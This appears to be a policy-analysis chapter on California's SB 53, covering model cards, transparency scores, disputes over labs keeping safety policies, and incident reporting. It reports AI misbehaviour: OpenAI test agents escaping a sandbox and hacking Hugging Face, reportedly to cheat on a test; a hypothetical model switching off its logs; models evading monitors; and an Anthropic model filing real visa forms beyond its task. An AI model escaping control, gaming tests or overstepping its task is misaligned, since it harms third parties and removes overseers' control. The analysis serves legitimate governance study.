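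OpenAI faces a similar trade-off. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test of whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the results were private, the model could not have learned the answers from the internet, but nobody else can repeat the test. With only 21 results, each one is worth almost 5 percent of the score, so a small change could easily be luck.

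### Missing and late cards in 2025

Labs have not always published model cards promptly. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later, on 16 April. Google held that a card could wait while a release was experimental, although the public was already using the model. Critics found the card sparse, and in August sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

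OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025 and published its card on 25 February. It released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI also released Grok 4 without a card on 9 July, which drew public criticism from safety researchers at rival labs. The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

SB 53 has no exemption for releases that a company calls experimental, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than 10^26 operations, publishing its card three weeks after release would now be illegal. The same goes for Grok 4. OpenAI could still skip a card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it isn't a frontier model. But the law now defines "frontier" by compute, so the model would have to have used no more than 10^26 operations.

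The labs' practice had begun to improve before the law took effect. In November 2025, Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch, with a separate report assessing the model against Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 on the day of release. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publishing cards even for small updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent cards and addenda, including ones for an image generator and an image classifier. SB 53 may well not cover some of those models, so the law may not be the only reason OpenAI publishes the cards.

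### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies can publish model cards promptly without becoming more open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how the company built its model (data, labor and computing power), the model itself (including its abilities and risks), and what happens after release. The researchers base the scores on public documents and information that companies submit. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

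| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral AI | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The fall is partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies that disclose little. But some companies in both editions also scored much lower, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral AI from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and may have fewer secrets to protect.

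The index and SB 53 cover different things. The researchers found companies most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. The transparency report that SB 53 requires covers none of these. OpenAI could therefore publish an excellent account of its cyber tests, comply fully with SB 53 and still score 35. Most of the index's indicators don't concern catastrophic risk, so it is also a poor guide to how well a company assesses that risk.

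### When a changed model needs a new card

SB 53 leaves it to each developer to propose when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, and some recent releases are hard to classify.

A new version with a new number clearly needs a new card, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published new cards for their 5.2 and 6.2 models. It is less clear whether an update that keeps the old name needs one, but OpenAI published three disclosures about GPT-6 Luna in 37 days. The first, on 22 September, was an appendix to the card for Astra, a model in the same family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October with tests of an updated version, and an addendum dated 29 October covers another update.

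OpenAI also uses addenda for specialized or related models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for the life sciences. An addendum can satisfy SB 53 if it contains the required facts and summaries. The Rosalind addendum reports its own results on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, as it should, because further training in biology could raise the abilities that the original card measured.

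Faster variants are harder to classify. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. If the weights are the same, Anthropic has changed only how it runs the model, so it probably doesn't have to publish a new report. Speed can still affect risk, because a hacker who has one hour before the defenders notice could get up to two and a half hours' worth of normal-speed work out of the model. A smaller model distilled from a large one is a new model because it has its own weights.

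Changes to safeguards raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, covered both configurations of the model. But suppose Fernhill releases a model with strong filters and relaxes them six months later. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, and the weights have not changed, so Fernhill could argue that it has not modified the model, even though users can now get help that the card described as blocked. The ban on misleading statements might force Fernhill to correct the card, but only if leaving the old description online counts as making a false statement.

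SB 53 also lacks a procedure for correcting model cards, and the labs have developed their own. Anthropic added a change log to its June card two days after release. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. A reader who downloaded either card on the first day would not know about the changes without checking it again.

Limited previews are the last difficult case, because they count as deployment unless their main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic published a full card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although only selected organizations could use it. OpenAI also published a full card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, during which it planned to continue testing with partners. OpenAI might have claimed the evaluation exemption, but that would have been risky because the partners were presumably also using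 the model for their own work.

OpenAI published another card for the wider launch, and again rated the model High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. SB 53 may not have required the second card, because a wider release does not by itself make a model new or substantially modified. A lab could therefore publish a card when it releases a model to twenty trusted partners and later open the model to everyone without publishing another, even though the new users might include criminals, whom the lab had no reason to consider when it wrote the first card.

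## Whether companies follow their own policies

Under SB 53, a company that skips a test it promised is in violation even if it has published a complete safety policy and a detailed model card. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of such violations twice in 2026. California sued OpenAI that November, but the title page of its complaint cites only laws older than SB 53. The state has not announced a finding that any developer broke its own policy. Some companies have rewritten their policies to promise less.

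### Broken promises and false statements

California law makes a large frontier developer liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own safety policy, or if it makes a false statement that the law forbids.

When Fernhill, the invented lab, skips the promised virus test for its fourth model, it breaks its policy. If Fernhill also writes in the model card, "we followed our safety policy in full", that sentence may be a second violation.

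No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its policy. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If Fernhill's head of testing had wrongly assured the chief executive in writing that the test took place, the exception would probably protect the sentence in the model card. If the chief executive never asked, she might have believed the sentence sincerely but not reasonably.

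This exception applies only to statements. A company that skips a test because it honestly misread its own policy has still failed to follow the policy, though a court might treat the violation as less severe.

The penalty for a violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so a customer or watchdog who spots a broken promise can do little more than publicize it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading labs it is a far smaller share. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes.

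The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations, because SB 53 does not define what makes up one violation. If Fernhill skipped its virus test for three models, it might owe up to $3 million for three violations, or up to $1 million if the court treated the skipped tests as one violation.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lies about its model's dangers breaks the law, but the act sets no penalty for it. To penalize it, the state would have to use another law, which the act allows.

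A company's website won't show that it skipped a test, and SB 53 provides no inspectors to check. The act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Without information from an employee, outsiders can only compare what a company promised in one document with what it reported in another. The public accusations of 2026 rest mostly on such comparisons.

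### Two disputes in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

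OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy and that the safeguards were required only for a model that combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

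Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the policy did not look ambiguous to him, and commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could hardly rule out long-range autonomy when an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks alone.

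The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, which published its narrower reading in the same report that announced the model, when it already knew which reading would let the release go ahead. It could have amended the policy first, as Calvin and the Midas Project both pointed out. In the report's introduction, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that the measures might not appear to meet the policy's standard. If the critics' reading is correct, good faith might excuse the sentence in the introduction but not the missing safeguards.

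The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

A similar dispute arose over Google's release of an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. The mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promises a new risk evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start.

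The inference is plausible, but the jump in scores doesn't prove it, because a model can also score higher when it uses more computing power on each answer. If Google did carry out the further evaluations, it kept its promise to test. It may still have published too late, since SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the day they deploy it.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. By then OpenAI had a separate policy for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts models into numbered risk tiers. None of the model cards for these releases assigned a tier for any risk, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*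 (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still its foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. In other words, OpenAI had assessed the models under one policy and saw the other largely as an explanation for regulators. But OpenAI designates the newer document as the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

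The framework's commitments are less clear than the accusation suggests. None of them explicitly requires OpenAI to publish a tier for every model. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it wide discretion. It commits more firmly to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and to publishing details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. SB 53 separately requires the model card to summarize the results of the assessments made under the framework. Together, these provisions require OpenAI to consider the tiers and tell the public what it found, but not necessarily to publish the tiers themselves.

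The rating system in the voluntary policy covers some of the same ground. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these ratings:

| Risk in the legal framework | Tiers | Rating in the GPT-5.6 card |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High, which OpenAI defines almost like tier 2 |
| Weapons | Three | High for biology and chemistry, again close to tier 2 |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement only, below High |
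| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

A reader who knows both documents can match their labels for cyberattacks and weapons. A court might call the missing number a technicality. The gap on manipulation does not matter in California.

The omission is more serious for loss of control, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does cover. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, as the Midas Project pointed out, and its rating for self-improvement covers only part of the danger. OpenAI's framework describes a tier 2 model as one that does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The GPT-6 Astra card included findings on evading monitors, but it did not include OpenAI's judgment on whether Astra had reached tier 2.

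Either OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control and left it out of the card, or it never assigned one. If it left the tier out, it would have to argue that the card's account of its alignment tests adequately summarized the results. If it never assigned one, it could point to the words "where appropriate and practicable" and to its warning that most of these tiers are exploratory, but it would have to explain how it reviewed a tier it had never assigned. Both defenses are arguable. Based on the public documents, the accusation looks weak for cyberattacks and weapons and fairly strong for loss of control, but only OpenAI's internal records could settle it.

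The Fortune article overstates the framework in one respect, by reporting that OpenAI committed itself to different safeguards for each tier.

If each of the three releases counts as one violation, OpenAI's maximum penalty would be $3 million. If a court counted the missing tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control separately, there would be nine violations and the maximum would be $9 million. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, stresses how little SB 53 requires. After the February release, he described it as telling companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

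### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state is investigating OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July 2026, experimental AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

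California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models without adequate safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about those safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

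Two of these allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice is unlawful.

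The state may have built the case on older laws for several reasons. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, and the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored may not be part of it. OpenAI's framework applies to internal models only "in some cases", so the company could argue that it had promised nothing about these tests. According to Mission Local, the state had also taken the position that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The older laws do not require the state to show a risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

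They also offer different remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay money it improperly obtained and give up any profits from them. The civil penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. There are two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, so if a court counted 80 incidents once against each of them, the total would be $400,000:

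80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The state could reach a higher figure by also counting misleading statements, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company far more than the penalties.

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it was working to address misaligned behavior by its models and that the case targets a problem every major lab faces. If other labs have the same problem, there may be reason to investigate them too, but OpenAI's public assurances could still have been misleading, as alleged.

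Four days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The nonprofits want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, so it is an open question whether private groups could use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a company's safety policy indirectly.

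### Promises to the White House

Before 2026, a company faced no penalty under a frontier AI law for breaking a safety promise, and outsiders had little evidence of whether it kept one. The most systematic attempt to find out examined eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do.

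Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. For each indicator, the researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. They gave a point only if they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

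The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, or about eight of 48 possible points (16 companies times three indicators). Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero on this commitment.

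These scores measure how much evidence companies published. They do not show that companies broke half their promises, nor does OpenAI's 83 percent show how carefully it worked. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to reveal how it catches disloyal employees. Some commitments were also a poor fit for some signatories, such as companies that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

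Wang and colleagues sensibly concluded that future commitments should be specific, suit the companies that make them, and come with a public account of how each company carried them out. SB 53 partly meets these goals by requiring summaries in model cards.

Companies occasionally publish both a precise limit and a result that exceeds it. In August 2025 xAI adopted a policy of not deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

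If SB 53 had been in force, this case would have been much simpler than the dispute over OpenAI's tiers, because anyone could have compared the two numbers. But xAI's June 2026 policy has no numerical thresholds, so a similar release today might not conflict with anything xAI has promised.

### Companies that loosened their promises

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by withdrawing it. The best-known example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards.

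Anthropic gave two main reasons: competition and the policy's effect on testing. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

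Fernhill illustrates Karnofsky's point. Suppose its policy requires it to stop selling a model if biology graduates complete 15 of 20 laboratory steps with the model's help, and the latest group completes 14 or 15, depending on how strictly the examiners mark one step. If a 15 would cost the company a year's sales, the examiners have a strong reason to mark strictly. They might report the result more honestly if the consequence were smaller. The weakness in the argument is that the report would then matter less, since Fernhill could admit that the model is dangerous and keep selling it.

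Some observers had expected this retreat. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They reasoned that leading labs depend on investors and suppliers of computing power who will not tolerate safety promises that reduce returns, so even a company founded on concern about safety will face pressure to put profit first. Kaplan's explanation fits this prediction fairly well, but it fits Anthropic's own argument against pausing alone equally well.

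In its latest AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as certain red lines approached, according to KQED. It added that the companies had done so while publicly suggesting they were open to pausing. In December 2025, METR had still found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies. However, the institute's finding covers changes of different sizes, and "weakened" can mean anything from a new exception to vaguer wording.

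OpenAI's legal framework is one of the vaguer ones. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but on development it states only that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This suggests that OpenAI would stop developing a model with unacceptable risk, but the framework does not explicitly commit it to doing so.

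SB 53 does little to prevent any of this. Once a company has weakened the framework the law requires and published its reasons, the state can enforce only the weaker version. Anthropic probably did not even have to give the state an explanation, because its promise to pause was in its voluntary policy.

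## Internal use and incident reports

Developers publish a model card when they release a model, but a model can do harm months earlier, during training, testing or internal use. In July 2026, for example, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. SB 53 addresses this earlier period by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and all frontier developers to report certain serious incidents. State officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for a report.

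### Before release

Suppose Fernhill, the invented lab, finishes training a model in January. In February its engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments on the company's servers. On 5 April the model finds a way to switch off some of the logs that record its work, and the engineers take two weeks to notice. Fernhill fixes the problem and releases the model in August. If the model card describes the episode, the public learns of it about four months after it happened. If Fernhill never releases the model, it does not have to publish a card.

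A model used inside the company can also be more dangerous than the version later released to customers. Engineers may give it access to code and servers that no customer could reach, and testers often turn off its safeguards to see what it can do without them.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they give the office in writing. The law does not require the office to approve that schedule.

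The duty covers only assessments that the company makes. Fernhill's safety policy has to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, so it could hardly avoid making some. But if the policy called for one assessment a year, Fernhill might have nothing to send for the other three quarters. The summaries can also arrive long after an event. If Fernhill sends one at the end of each quarter, the state might first learn of the April episode on 30 June, 86 days after it happened.

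Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law. There is good reason for this secrecy, since an honest summary might explain how a model got around its monitors, which could help an attacker. But outsiders also can't tell whether a company's summary is thorough, or whether the company sent one at all. The act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries, so a company that sends a thorough one may get no response.

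Illinois will also require that regular summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

### The Hugging Face attack

The two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off, and reached the open internet before they hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they also worked together through message boards with no human involved. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), said hundreds of AI agents had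 taken part. Presumably many copies of the two models were running at once.

OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

SB 53 requires a developer to report any "critical safety incident", which the act defines as any of four kinds of event. The table lists them under short names and compares each with what happened in July.

| Incident | What the definition requires | The Hugging Face attack |
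|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Unauthorized access to, or changing or removal of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The conduct fits, but the damage was apparently far too small |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injury |
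| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack doesn't count as a case of compromised weights or loss of control, because both definitions require death or bodily injury. Property damage isn't enough, so the attack would not have met either definition even if OpenAI's models had destroyed every file on Hugging Face's servers.

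It is less clear whether the attack counts as catastrophic harm. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both are on the law's list of dangerous conduct. But on the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm reaches the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm also qualifies, because the definition mentions "harm" without specifying an amount and courts must interpret the act liberally. Even then, smaller harm might qualify only if the attack had carried a foreseeable risk of a much larger disaster.

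The attack comes closest to meeting the definition of deception, which has three conditions and does not require injury. First, the models must have used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. Escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deceptive, though hiding the escape from OpenAI's monitors would be. Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the July test as a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards. If OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, it was not designed to elicit deception, so any deception during it probably meets this condition.

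The state's best argument rests on the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could accept that the models deceived OpenAI and still conclude that an attack on one website did not make a billion-dollar disaster much more likely. But much of the worry about such disasters is about models that can escape from a leading lab and break into another company unaided.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet the threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wants to amend the act, says it is "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met it. The state's position is strong on injury and the scale of the harm, but "unclear" better describes whether the attack met the deception clause. OpenAI's records of what the models hid, and from whom, might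 settle that question.

### Waiting for harm

Three of the four definitions require harm to have already happened. Suppose a thief copies Fernhill's model weights on Monday and plans to use them in an attack on Friday. Until the attack injures someone, Fernhill has no critical safety incident to report. This also weakens the law's emergency deadline, which gives a developer 24 hours to alert the authorities when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft poses such a risk, but the deadline doesn't apply because the theft isn't a critical safety incident.

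A broader definition would include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. The Hugging Face attack caused some harm to its victim and was a near miss for something worse. A state that received reports of near misses could learn from them before anyone got hurt. It would also receive many more reports, and officials would have to work out which ones mattered. In their November report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information.

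The reporting duty is also limited to frontier models. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Smaller models like these may fall well below the compute threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving them but does not require it, and criminals who download such models are unlikely to report their own misuse.

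### Deadlines in four jurisdictions

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If a life is in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to inform the police or another suitable authority. Illinois allows only 72 hours for ordinary incidents and has the same 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. New York has the same deadlines as Illinois, and WAND's *AI regulation* quotes a remark that the Illinois provisions closely mirror New York law.

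In the EU, the Code of Practice sets the deadline according to the harm.

| | Ordinary deadline | Most urgent deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours, for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours, for imminent danger to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority |
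| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours, for imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health or property | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would probably have made no difference in July, even if both laws had been in force. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions in the California and New York laws, so an incident that falls outside California's definition is likely to fall outside the other two.

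The European categories fit the attack much better because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by the research group GovAI. GovAI still found the European system lacking because it does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

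The American laws have a similar weakness. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. California's reporting form needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. If Fernhill's logs were overwritten after 30 days, it could file a valid report on day 15 and have no logs left to show an investigator two months later. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve.

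When a reporting deadline starts only once the company discovers an incident, a lab with poor monitoring may find the incident months late, or never, without breaking the deadline. After the Hugging Face attack, developers found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang.

The reports are also exempt from the public records law, so Californians will learn little from them directly. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, with the incidents anonymized and combined. The summary covers only critical safety incidents, and if the state keeps to its reading of that definition, the first one will leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

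### Anthropic's visa applications

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case, in which Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way across May and August.

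The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself.

This was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, since it injured nobody and the model seems to have been trying to finish its task, not to deceive Anthropic. A regulator would still want to know about it, because looking for another route when the approved one fails could be dangerous in a more capable model or on a more sensitive website. Anthropic disclosed the incident about five months after the earliest applications, and a less open company could have chosen not to disclose it at all.

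The White House responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. The following day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and other stages.

SB 53 could give federal guidance more force. California may accept the guidance in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal standards would then break state law if it failed to meet them. The October practices might not qualify, but a future reporting process could.

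### Proposals to widen the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, and signing a law that did not cover the attack, according to Pho. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties before training began, so it would have applied to models at the stage the two OpenAI models had reached. It is harder to know whether those duties would have prevented the escape, because OpenAI already had a safety policy and a sandbox. A legal duty to have them would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to improve them.

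OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a year after lobbying against it. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, which it defined narrowly as behavior that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

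The proposal would fix part of the problem. It covers the right period, does not require an injury, and would make it harder for a company to miss an incident by not looking. But its definition is tailored to the Hugging Face attack. A model that sabotaged OpenAI's own monitoring would not qualify, because OpenAI is not a third party. Anthropic's visa application incident would probably not qualify either, since the model used a public form and apparently compromised no confidential information.

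Some observers also suspected a commercial motive. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the technology executive Darren Kimura told Fortune that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs as easily. The company could also use the request to reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer. These motives are a good reason for legislators to write their own definition of an incident, but they don't make the proposal a bad one. Monitoring a model that can hack other companies is a reasonable cost of building it.

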